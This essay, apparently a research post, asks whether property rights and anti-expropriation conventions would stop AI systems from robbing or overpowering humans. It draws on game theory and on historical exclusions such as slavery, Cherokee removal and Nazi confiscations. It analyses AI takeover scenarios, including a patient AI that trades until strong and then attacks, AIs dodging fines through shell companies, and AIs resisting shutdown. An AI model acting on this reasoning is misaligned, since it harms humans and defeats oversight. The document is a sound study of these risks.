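A system that expects to have used half of its wealth before anyone excludes it has only the other half to lose, so it would accept twice the risk. A system that cares more about keeping what it has than about getting richer would accept less. Guive considers a standard thought experiment about AI risk, in which an AI system wants only to own as many paperclips as possible. Such a system would be close to risk-neutral, but he argues that even it might prefer to work, invest and buy paperclips if revolution were risky enough.

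### Could the line stop at owners who produce nothing?

In the interview, Guive described three tiers of AI system above humans, all of which do useful work. The A systems are the weakest and the C systems are the best. He said that if the B and C systems robbed humans, the A systems would worry that they were next.

Filan did not see why they should. The A systems, unlike humans, would still produce something, so the AI systems could exclude only those who produce nothing. In Schelling's terms, "nothing" stands out from other levels of output just as "none" stands out from other amounts of gas.

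Guive replied that the A systems will not be useful forever. Better systems will probably replace them one day, and they will then have to live on their savings, as humans do. An A system that expects this, like anyone else who hopes to retire, should oppose a rule that lets others rob those who aren't useful.

Inheritance law is a rough parallel. The dead produce nothing and cannot punish anyone, but courts still enforce their wills. One reason may be that living owners expect to die and want their own wills enforced. But the heirs are alive and have their own interest in the will, which may also explain why courts enforce it.

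Guive's reply works best if AI systems keep improving after humans become obsolete. Filan thought this plausible, but he could imagine the designs eventually reaching a limit. Guive answered that an economy can change without improving. If customers get tired of one toy and want another, the systems best at making the first toy may lose their jobs to systems better at making the second.

AI systems might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Guive asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design an AI system to be easy to upgrade and keep records of how they trained it, whereas nobody designed the human brain. Guive thought upgrading humans did not have to be equally easy, but that humans should not be shut out completely.

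The best systems might still be confident that they would never become obsolete. Guive relies on the threat that weaker systems will withhold work to address this case. But the weaker systems would do that only if they feared being excluded next, so this reply depends on the first one being right about the weaker systems.

The "produces nothing" rule has a weakness that neither of them mentioned. A human could escape it by sweeping a floor for an hour a week. The AI systems would then be back to setting a threshold for how much work is enough, which Hoffman and colleagues' model predicts will slide. That would give the AI systems a better reason to worry. A rule that excluded humans for being human would not have this problem, because an obsolete AI system would still be an AI system.

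### Would one exclusion lead to another?

Guive's argument depends on whether AI systems would expect the exclusion to spread. They would invest less or demand higher pay only if they thought robbing humans had made their own property less safe. If they regarded it as a one-off, they would only have to reach an agreement and win the fight, and both could take little effort against a weak group that is easy to identify.

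*Might law save us* explains why an exclusion might spread. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone has seen that this can work and has more reason to expect others to join the next attempt. Many members of the first majority should therefore expect a real chance of being in the next minority. Some may be confident that they will always be on the winning side, but they still need the support of members who lack that confidence.

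According to the same post, this fear would fade if an obvious boundary separated the victims from everyone else and society had no other boundary as clear. The robbery might then look like a special case, and the members could expect one another to stop there. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot combinations, which would blur the boundary, and warns against separate laws for humans and robots.

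Small differences in these expectations can change the decision. Suppose humans own 1 percent of all wealth, and AI systems see a 10 percent chance that robbing them will lead to a second exclusion, this time of the weakest fifth of AI systems. A system that has no idea how it will rank by then faces a 2 percent risk of being excluded, so it should refuse. A system that is certain to stay near the top faces no risk and should agree. If the chance of a second exclusion were 4 percent, the uncertain system's risk would be 0.8 percent, and it should agree too.

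The expectation that exclusion would spread could also harm humans. Filan worried that each AI system might have a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of starting to expropriate others, and that once one had started, the rest would have less reason to hold back. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39 percent. Guive found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another. They have a reason to do so if they fear a general collapse of the convention, but if policing fails, the same fear is a reason for each to take what it can before the others do.

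In the conversation, Guive guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is about 5 to 10 percent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the risk that remains even with property rights came from the possibility of a single dominant AI system. With many systems, the danger is that they come to see humans as a special case. Europe's colonial powers saw the peoples they conquered in much the same way, yet for a century they did not take one another's colonies.

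## Conventions that excluded a group and lasted

An AI system deciding whether to help rob humans would want to know whether groups that exclude some people usually go on to exclude others. Human history cannot show what AI systems would do, but in several cases a group stripped some people of their rights and its remaining members continued to trust one another.

### The lifeboat

Scott Alexander, who proposed the Schelling fence, also made up a story about how a majority picks a victim. Ten people on a lifeboat have run out of food and agree to draw lots to decide whom to eat. Before anyone draws, Albert shouts that they should eat Bob. Everyone except Bob prefers this to the lottery, because it cuts their chance of being eaten from one in ten to zero. They eat Bob, who differed from the others only in that Albert named him first.

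When they get hungry again, all nine survivors try Albert's trick at once, and each shouts a different name. A castaway has a one in nine chance of dying if they draw lots, but one in eight if somebody else picks at random, so nobody wants to let another person choose. The next morning, eight of them name Charlotte, the only blonde on the boat. Nobody dislikes blondes, but each of the eight expected the others to notice her hair, as Schelling's players expected each other to notice the only house on the map.

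The eight who remain cannot agree on anyone. Erica is the only Canadian, Frank is the only Episcopalian and Greg is richer than the rest, so everyone can suggest a division that leaves somebody else in the minority. Alexander admits he does not know what happens next. In his story, exclusion repeats as long as one person clearly stands out and stalls when several people stand out about equally. But nobody is safe even then, since somebody can always shout first, as Albert did. The castaways also keep getting hungry and need another victim, whereas robbers might be satisfied with what they have taken.

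*How to choose your victim* (Abbink and Doğan, 2019) tested a milder version on 860 people in Amsterdam and Cologne. Each member of a group of four could nominate one of the others or nobody. If three players all nominated the fourth, he lost his payoff and they gained. In repeated games, players often agreed on a victim even when they gained little, and more often when they gained more. The 2013 working paper of the same title found that richer and poorer players were equally strong focal points, so a victim did not have to look weak or have more to take.

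Abbink and Doğan found no evidence that players joined in because they feared becoming the victim. The risk of being the next victim did not reliably stop them either. But the sums were small, and a victim lost some money rather than all his rights. In *Shifting Punishment on Minorities*, Roland, Bauer and colleagues used ethnicity, a marker that people already knew from outside the laboratory. They found that members of the majority systematically shifted punishment onto innocent members of a minority.

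### When a majority has reason to stop

A majority may stop excluding people even if its next victim would be easy to identify. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, modelled a society in which nobody can make binding political promises. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any challenger, and it must contain no group that could break away and rule alone. Their earlier paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), found that under majority rule a coalition of three can meet this test but a coalition of two generally cannot, because one partner is usually stronger and can throw the other out.

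A simple example illustrates Guive's argument. Three parties have power of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total can rob the rest. The parties with 3 and 4 could rob the party with 5. But the party with 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could rob the party with 3, so the party with 3 refuses to join. The weaker partner in any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so nobody robs anybody.

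If a fourth, very weak party with a power of 0.1 is added, the three stronger parties can rob it safely. The fear of being next still protects them from one another, because if two of them robbed the third, the stronger of the two could then rob the weaker. The weak party also cannot form a lasting coalition with any two of the others, since the stronger of those two would hold more than half the coalition's power.

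A fourth party with more power changes the result. If it has a power of 2, it can join the parties with 3 and 4 against the party with 5. If coalitions divide the spoils in proportion to power, each of these three gets more than it would in any other coalition of three. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise found conditions in which the ruling coalition leaves out the most powerful individuals. So the excluded party is not always the weakest, but a party too weak to affect anyone's calculations is in a bad position.

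The model assumes that everyone can foresee the whole sequence, whereas real majorities have had to guess. This example also assumes that robbery does no damage to the economy. In all five cases below, a group was excluded, so they cannot show how often the fear of setting a precedent prevents exclusion. Rulers who dropped such a plan would have left few records of it. But the cases can show whether exclusion has to spread once it begins.

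### American slavery and the "one drop" rule

By 1860, slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million enslaved people. Those people had a market value of about $3 billion, more than the country had invested in railroads and factories combined. Among white people, property was secure, courts enforced contracts, and lenders accepted enslaved people as collateral. White owners kept investing although they could see that the law gave black people no secure right even to their own bodies.

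Colonial lawmakers had made the line hard to cross. In 1656 Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an enslaved woman and an English planter, won her freedom in Virginia, partly because she was a baptised Christian. Virginia's assembly decided in 1662 that a child would be free or enslaved according to the mother's status, and in 1667 that baptism did not free a slave. These laws trapped the people they excluded, and they also meant white colonists could be sure that neither poverty nor a change of religion would make them slaves.

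Abraham Lincoln argued that slaveholders' reasons for enslaving others could also justify enslaving the slaveholders themselves. In a private note, probably from 1854, he imagined a slaveholder who claims the right to enslave people with darker skin. Lincoln warned that, by that rule, the slaveholder should become the slave of the first man he meets whose skin is fairer than his own. If the slaveholder appeals to intelligence instead, he should become the slave of the first man he meets who is more intelligent.

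Lincoln's argument works against a threshold, but slaveholders relied on a category rather than ranking people by shade. Segregationists made the category stricter after slavery ended. From 1785 Virginia's law drew the line at one-quarter African ancestry. The state lowered it to one-sixteenth in 1910, and in 1924 it required a white person to have no trace of African ancestry. This was the "one drop" rule, which Hoffman and colleagues use to explain how segregation could be enforced. Virginia still counted people with up to one-sixteenth Native American ancestry as white, because some prominent families claimed descent from Pocahontas.

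The threshold for who counted as black shifted, as the model of categorical norms would predict, but this affected only people of mixed ancestry. Exclusion had spread in a similar way before the Civil War, until it reached almost everyone classified as black. Free black people could own property in many states, but in 1859 Arkansas ordered them to leave or be enslaved. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a person accused of escaping could not testify, and the official hearing the case earned $10 for sending him into slavery and $5 for releasing him.

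Some white people feared that slavery would be extended to them. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that slavery was good for labourers in general, and Republicans quoted him as a warning to white workers. Northerners also resented a law that could make them help catch fugitives. This is evidence for Guive's mechanism, although the fears were mixed with moral objections to slavery and with a struggle over who would settle the western territories.

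Slavery eventually led to the Civil War, in which at least 620,000 soldiers died and about 180,000 black men served in the Union army, but by then it had lasted for roughly two centuries. Emancipation ended about $3 billion of slaveholders' legal claims, nearly all without compensation. People evidently understood "no property in human beings" as a rule about one kind of property. Other owners did not conclude that their farms or factories would be next, and President Andrew Johnson even gave former Confederates back land that the army had set aside for freed people.

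### The Cherokee and the treaties that came later

Guive uses the removal of the Cherokee from the south-eastern United States as an example of exclusion that backfired. As he tells it, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without being worse off. Many Cherokee did, and they also adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, abandoned Jefferson's policy. Guive blames racist ideology and the government's inability to police the settlers.

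Jefferson's policy was less of an alternative than this suggests. In 1802 his administration agreed to end Native American land claims in Georgia in return for the state's western territory. The following year he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off. Guive himself calls the exchange "semi-coerced" in his AXRP interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, and says he is not an expert on the period.

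The Cherokee had met the test that white Americans claimed to care about, but they were still forced off their land. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia, which was already giving the land to white citizens by lottery, ignored the ruling. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the land, over the objections of the elected chief and most of the nation. Soldiers drove out some 16,000 people in 1838, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died.

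White landowners showed little sign of fearing for their own titles. In 1836 people bought about 20 million acres of federal land, a record at the time. Much of this was speculation, but people don't speculate in land if they expect the government to take it back. The exclusion spread to other Native nations and later affected the Cherokee again. The government had promised them their new land permanently, but starting in 1898 Congress broke up their common holdings to prepare for the creation of Oklahoma.

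Guive argues that the real harm came from the reaction of the tribes further west. They had seen what happened to the Cherokee and had good reason not to trust American promises, and he thinks their distrust worsened the Indian Wars. This would be a different harm from fear among white owners. The Cherokee had kept an agreement, and other excluded groups learned that keeping one would not protect them.

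The claim is plausible but hard to test. The United States signed over a hundred more treaties with Native nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871, so the tribes did not stop negotiating, though many had little choice. They also had more immediate reasons to fight, including settlers on their land and the destruction of the buffalo herds. The United States lost around 1,500 soldiers and spent at least $30 million in the Seminole War in Florida, but the war began in 1835, before the army removed the Cherokee. It is therefore better evidence of the cost of removing people who resisted than of the effects of a bad reputation. A fair test would compare what similar tribes demanded before and after they learned of the Cherokee removal.

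### The English monasteries

Religious houses owned perhaps a quarter of England's cultivated land in 1535 and none five years later. In 1536 Parliament closed houses with an income below £200 a year, while praising the larger ones for their good conduct. Henry VIII's officials then pressed the larger houses to surrender, and the last did so in 1540. In the next decade the Crown also took the endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead.

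This exclusion clearly spread, because the £200 threshold lasted only as long as the king was content with what he got from the houses below it. An abbot who accepted the first closures because his own income was £300 would have been wrong to feel safe. Hoffman and colleagues' model does not explain the spread, because the king did not have to guess whether another enforcer would join him. He needed money, especially for war, and the larger houses had more of it.

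A lay landowner would have been right. The Crown sold much of the land to gentry, merchants and nobles, who then had a strong interest in keeping it secure. When Henry's daughter Mary brought England back to Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament accepted the pope's authority only after Rome agreed that the buyers could keep the land. Monks could leave religious life, and many received pensions, but the monastery that owned the land could not become a lay landowner.

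The monastery closures helped provoke a northern rebellion in 1536, which tens of thousands of people joined, and the poor lost a source of alms. But *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) compared parishes by how much monastic property they had contained, and found economic gains in the places affected. Monastic land had been relatively free of customary tenure, the inherited terms that made it hard for a lord to change rents or reorganise farms. Once the Crown sold this land, its new owners could use it more commercially. On other land, customary tenure survived into the twentieth century.

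Parishes affected by the closures later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation and higher yields. More of their people worked outside farming, and the parishes eventually became more industrial. Heldring and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the commercialisation of society helped cause the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

Parishes where the monasteries' land was taken did better than the rest, so the seizures are unlikely to have ruined investment there. If the closures had also made landowners across the country a little more nervous, parishes with and without monastic land would both have suffered, and a comparison between them would not detect it. The gains also depended on the monasteries having owned land that was unusually easy to trade, so seizing property already in commercial use would not bring the same benefit.

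### Jewish managers in German firms

When the Nazis took power in January 1933, Jews made up 0.8 percent of Germany's population but held about 16 percent of senior positions in firms listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. By the end of the year, about a third of those positions had gone to others or disappeared. By 1938 almost no Jewish managers were left. No law explicitly required private firms to dismiss them until November 1938. Some firms cited laws that did not apply to them as a pretext, and some managers pushed out Jewish colleagues to advance their own careers.

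Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, measured how much firms lost by dismissing their Jewish managers. For 655 firms, they used the share of managers who were Jewish in 1932, before the dismissals, to predict how each firm's performance would change. Using the actual dismissal dates could have misled them, because firms are more likely to dismiss managers when business is already going badly.

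Jewish managers had made up 22 percent of senior managers in the average firm that had employed any. That firm's share price fell by 10.3 log points, or just under 10 percent, compared with firms that had employed none, and the gap remained in 1943. Dividends fell by about 7.5 percent, and the return on assets by 4.1 percentage points. In total, the dismissals reduced the value of listed firms by an amount equal to 1.8 percent of one year's gross national product.

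The cause was probably the loss of skilled people. Share prices fell only at firms where many of the university-educated managers had been Jewish, or where Jewish managers had held many of the connections to other companies. Losing such managers reduced share prices about as much at firms that the regime favoured as at other firms. Huber and colleagues found no statistically significant effects on other firms in the same region or industry.

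These estimates do not measure fear of precedent, because the method removes anything that affected all firms in a given year, including any general fear that the government would take more property. Another result in the study comes closer to measuring it. Shares in firms that the public regarded as Jewish fell after 1935 but had recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over all of them. Investors apparently thought the property was safe again under non-Jewish owners, although wartime controls on share trading make 1943 prices a rough guide.

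Other German owners were not completely safe. In 1933 the government forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, who was not Jewish, to give up his patents and control of his companies. But the economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argued in 2006 that most private industrialists kept their firms and considerable freedom to run them. The regime excluded Jews from jobs, then from business, and then committed mass murder against them. It also murdered Roma and disabled people, and enslaved and killed millions in the countries it conquered, until it was defeated in the Second World War.

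### How far Niemöller's warning goes

Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, wrote the best-known warning that exclusion spreads. In his confession, the Nazis come for one group after another, and he says nothing because he belongs to none of them. By the time they come for him, nobody is left to speak for him. Guive imagines AI systems reasoning in the same way about humans.

Niemöller supported Hitler at first. According to Guive, he did not object to discrimination against people he considered Jews, and he turned against the regime only when it targeted Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Guive concludes that the removal of rights went further than Niemöller had expected.

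But the Nazis had not moved the line very far. Their civil service law of April 1933 already covered anyone with one Jewish grandparent, whatever that person's religion, while Niemöller thought of Jews as a religious group. The change came later that year, when Protestant churches began applying the state's definition to their own clergy. His experience is good evidence that bystanders can misjudge whom a rule excludes, especially if they have not asked the people enforcing it.

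The police arrested Niemöller in 1937 because he had organised opposition to the regime's church policy, not because the regime had worked its way down a list to Lutheran pastors. He spent most of the next eight years in concentration camps. Most Protestant pastors who kept quiet stayed free. The Nazis did attack Communists, trade unionists and Jews in turn, so Niemöller was right that they would not stop at one group. But silence was usually the safer choice for a German who belonged to none of those groups and cared only about his own safety. This weakens the case that self-interest alone would make AI systems speak up.

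### Tasmania

Guive accepts that Tasmania comes closest to a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800. By then, its small population had fewer tools than other hunter-gatherers, and some anthropologists think the islanders had lost the ability to make fire, though others dispute this. Colonists killed hundreds of Aboriginal people in the 1820s and early 1830s. The government then moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died.

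Guive told AXRP that the Tasmanian case differs from the future he expects in two ways. The gap in technology was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property, whereas humans and AI systems would have shared one for a long time before the gap grew that large. He overstates the case when he adds that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1831 the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded some of the last groups still resisting to stop fighting, and historians still argue about what he promised them. Aboriginal Tasmanians also have living descendants.

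Sheep farmers made money from the land, and colonists continued to respect one another's titles to it. The colonists needed very little from the people they had displaced.

### When exclusion was cheap

Excluding a group did little to frighten everyone else when a clear test determined who belonged to it, even if people could not see the difference. Homer Plessy, whose challenge to segregated railway carriages reached the Supreme Court in 1896, looked white and had to tell the conductor about his one black great-grandparent to get himself arrested. Jewish members of Germany's business elite were hardly distinguishable from the other members, so officials checked baptismal records. These tests reassured the majority because its members could prove that they did not belong to the excluded group.

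The people a convention protected were even safer if nobody could cross the line between them and the excluded group. A rule that let an enslaved person become free by converting, or a Cherokee keep his land by farming it, would also have raised the question of whether a white person who stopped going to church or farmed badly could lose the same rights. A rule based on ancestry avoided that question. Similarly, the £200 limit reassured the larger monasteries only briefly, because the king could raise it. Raising it did not threaten lay landowners, because they were not monasteries, whatever their income.

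The majority's need for the excluded group also mattered, but slavery shows that need alone did not protect a group. Planters badly needed enslaved workers and still excluded them, because they could be forced to work. A group was protected only if it could offer something the majority could not take by force. The Mongols are said to have considered turning northern China into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them that living farmers would pay more in taxes. Guive uses the story to show that conquerors seldom take everything, but the adviser's argument gives them less reason to spare a group that produces nothing to tax.

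Rulers sometimes excluded a group even when it was hard to replace. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asians, who made up less than 1 percent of the population but owned 90 percent of businesses and paid 90 percent of taxes, according to figures that Huber and colleagues cite. Many of the businesses failed under their new owners, and later governments invited the former owners back. Guive would call the expulsion irrational, as he calls Jackson's removal policy, and he expects AI systems that weigh costs to behave better.

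Henry VIII judged the risks fairly well. He took land from owners who could barely resist and sold it to people who could have resisted him, and the buyers defended their new titles out of self-interest. Georgia's land lottery gave ordinary white citizens a similar stake in Cherokee removal. Guive's weaker AI systems are supposed to protect humans by demanding higher wages or refusing to work, but stronger systems could offer them a share of what humans own. The weaker systems would have less reason to object if they trusted the line to hold and received part of the proceeds.

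## A line around all legal persons

A line around all legal persons is the widest of the three and the only one already in use. Courts, banks and tax offices treat legal persons as possible owners. If two AI systems had to guess which owners the other would respect, they could both start with those the law recognises, much as new states kept the borders they had inherited.

Every human being is a legal person, however young, ill or idle. So are companies, cities and states, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) also lists ships. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017, and voters in Everett, Washington, approved legal rights for the Snohomish River in 2024. This mixture is useful to humans because it includes babies and rivers, which cannot bargain or defend themselves, so an AI system that accepted the existing list would not be applying a test of ability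 that humans might fail.

Public registers of births, companies and land make the line easier to check, but they often don't show who owns a company. That gap might protect humans. If humans and AI systems both held property through companies, a thief who wanted to rob only humans would first have to find out which companies humans owned, and robbing a company with shareholders of both kinds would hurt both. But a determined government can still single out one group's companies. In June 1938 Germany classed a company as Jewish if Jews held more than a quarter of its capital, or if it had even one Jewish director.

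Theories differ on whether "legal person" is a yes-or-no status. Liebman describes an orthodox theory, in which anything with legal rights or duties is a person, and a bundle theory, in which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, some of which an entity may lack. A convention against expropriation could avoid that dispute if its only test were whether an entity can legally own property in its own name.

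### AI systems in the law of late 2026

AI systems cannot own property in their own name. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are themselves the property of the companies that make them, which may copy, change or delete them. A rule against expropriating legal persons would therefore protect developers from their own AI systems. It would forbid a system from escaping to somebody else's computers, but would not forbid anyone from deleting the system.

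Several American states have moved to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, from AI to weather. Utah defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well as those of individuals, so it cannot give AI systems a company's status either. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

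Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" throughout its code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. Its sponsor says they then couldn't own property, employ people or marry. Legislators have also introduced bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, and a Kentucky representative has requested one for 2027.

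Many sponsors worry more about blame than about property. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that the Kentucky bill is meant to stop criminals from blaming an AI system. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts that concern but objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or requires legislators to revisit it as the science develops.

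Delaware may give AI systems another way inside the line around legal persons. A draft bill from June 2026 would create the "artificial intelligence company", which could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, with an AI system as its manager and no human staff. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article from the Canadian law firm Fasken, explains that the company would still need a member, roughly a shareholder, who could be a human or another company. The member would have to put in capital but would usually not be liable for the company's debts. Each company would have to tell business partners that it was autonomous, log its actions and stay out of banking. The legislature returns in January 2027. If passed, the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

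In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai argue that a legal form gives injured parties somebody to hold responsible. Fasken also notes a financial motive. Company fees and taxes bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a similar kind of company in May 2026, although Lopušek writes in the Slovak blog post *Neľudská osoba* that the bill still requires a human administrator. Governments competing for fees might bring AI systems inside the line without ever deciding that they deserve to be there.

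Even under the Delaware bill, the AI manager would own nothing, because the property would belong to the company. The manager would care about a theft from the company only if it could use the company's money for its own ends, or if its goals included the company's success. So AI systems have a stake in the existing line only if lawmakers admit them as owners, or if they control companies closely enough that the companies' property is theirs in practice. Otherwise the rule protects everyone except them, and they would have little reason to keep it once they were strong enough to break it.

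### Salib and Goldstein's case for letting AI systems in

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The systems they have in mind have different goals from ours, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that humans could not be sure of controlling them. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side has reason to make its attack permanent, because the other may strike back if it recovers.

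The table gives the payoffs under present law, with the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

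Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help, they argue, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. They also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make AIs with this right work for them, and the AIs would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they would obey. But the AIs would attack if being exploited were slightly worse or fighting slightly less damaging to them. Humans also could not credibly promise to respect the right as AIs grew more capable, since it would benefit the AIs only by making humans worse off.

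Humans and AIs could both gain from trade. Humans might offer computing power, for example, and AIs might offer a cure for a disease. Courts could enforce billions of small bargains, and either side would lose all future bargains by attacking. Courts could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a repeated game. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that peace is worth 3,000 to each side, as before, and that trade adds a further *t* every year. Each year there is a chance *s* that trade will end for some outside reason. On average, trade is then worth *t*/*s* in total. If one side can get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, it does better to keep the peace when

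3,000 + *t*/*s* > 5,000

If trade is worth 200 a year and has a 5 percent chance of ending each year, peace is worth 7,000 and neither side should attack first. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because each side has to expect the other to choose it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could serve as a Schelling point for peace, even if it could not be enforced.

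### What if humans have nothing to sell?

If trade with humans is worth nothing, *t* is zero and both sides face the original game again. Salib and Goldstein answer that humans may have something to sell for longer than many people expect. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire somebody who is worse than you at everything. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could clean its laboratory in one hour. A human would need five hours at $15 an hour. The system does better to pay the human $75 and spend the hour earning $1,000.

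But the system might be able to run a simpler AI that cleans the laboratory for $10. Nobody would then pay a human more than $10 for the same job, or $2 an hour, which might not cover the cost of food. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on or that the trade would be valuable enough to prevent a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans.

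Guive's argument works even if humans have nothing to sell, but only if there are several AI systems. Salib and Goldstein model a game with only two players, and they think the first very capable AI system and all its copies might act as one player. Fear of other AI systems could not keep such a system peaceful, but trade still could if humans had something it wanted.

The two arguments could therefore cover different periods. While human labour is still valuable, AI systems might keep the peace for the sake of trade and get used to a law that covers both sides. If human labour later became worthless, they would already share that law with humans and might be reluctant to disturb it. But this requires that several independent AI systems own property by then and that none of them has decided that "human" is an obvious place to draw a new line.

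### Rich AI systems and off-switches

An AI system with property rights could use its income to buy computers, influence and eventually weapons. The calculation above compares attacking now with never attacking, but a patient system could do better than either by trading until it was much stronger and then attacking. Salib and Goldstein doubt that rights would make things worse overall. They argue that wherever rights affect an AI system's behaviour, the expected effect is beneficial, and that a system that owns property has something courts can take away if it commits fraud or tries to seize power.

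That threat might be easy to avoid. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can split a business among many of them and give each very little money, as Claudio Zucca points out in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An AI system could do the same, keeping its wealth in one company and breaking the rules through another. A fine would then close a company that had almost no money. The register would still show who was a legal person, but it would be much less useful for punishing anyone.

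Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose any personhood for today's leading AI systems and call it "both unjustified and disastrous". Others worry that rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could allow a reversible suspension that stores the system's state, even if the system had a right to go on existing. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Allowing suspension may reassure humans, but it makes the bargain worse for AI systems, because a system that could be suspended for years on suspicion would have less reason to rely on its rights, even if its state were safely stored.

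Governments could also revoke the rights entirely. In the calculation above, with trade worth 200 a year, peace is the better choice only while the yearly chance of trade ending is below 10 percent. If an AI system thought there was a 20 percent chance each year that a new government would cancel its rights, peace would be worth only 4,000 to it, and attacking would be the better choice. Governments would also be more tempted to revoke the rights as AI systems got richer, because there would be more to confiscate. A three-year experiment like Delaware's is a sensible way to test a new kind of company, but it could not give an AI system much confidence that its rights would last beyond the third year.

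### Who can redraw the line?

Humans face the same danger if AI systems come to control the law. Liebman argues that legal personhood has no stable meaning and that lawmakers adjust it to suit their political and moral views. The sponsor of Utah's law said it defined personhood as "a human being, and that's it", although companies remain persons in Utah. A 2023 North Dakota bill would originally have denied personhood to companies and government bodies as well as AI, but legislators cut it down to a general definition of "person" before passing it.

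The law has not always treated every human as a legal person, as American slavery showed. Under civil death, the law treated some convicts as if they had died. In France, until the government abolished the practice in 1854, these convicts' property passed to their heirs and their marriages ended. Rhode Island applied a version to prisoners serving life sentences until its Supreme Court struck the law down in 2022. Because the penalty followed a conviction for a serious crime, it worked more like an exception for conduct than the exclusion of a group, and other property owners had little reason to worry.

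Germany's treatment of its Jewish citizens was a carve-out. The Reich Citizenship Law of 1935 took away their political rights but left them as German nationals. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews with assets worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks to register them all, so officials knew what there was to take. On 25 November 1941, a decree stripped Jews living abroad of their nationality and transferred their property to the state. Officials counted much of occupied Poland and the occupied Soviet Union as "abroad", so Jews deported there lost everything they still owned when they crossed the border. The Nazis murdered most of them. Officials did not count Auschwitz or Theresienstadt as abroad, so they used older confiscation laws to take the property of Jews deported to those camps.

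The government did all this without repealing the first section of the German civil code, under which every human being has legal capacity from birth. It used nationality and ancestry to divide people who were all legal persons on paper. A convention based on legal personality could fail in the same way. AI systems could declare some persons' property forfeit while still recognizing all humans as persons.

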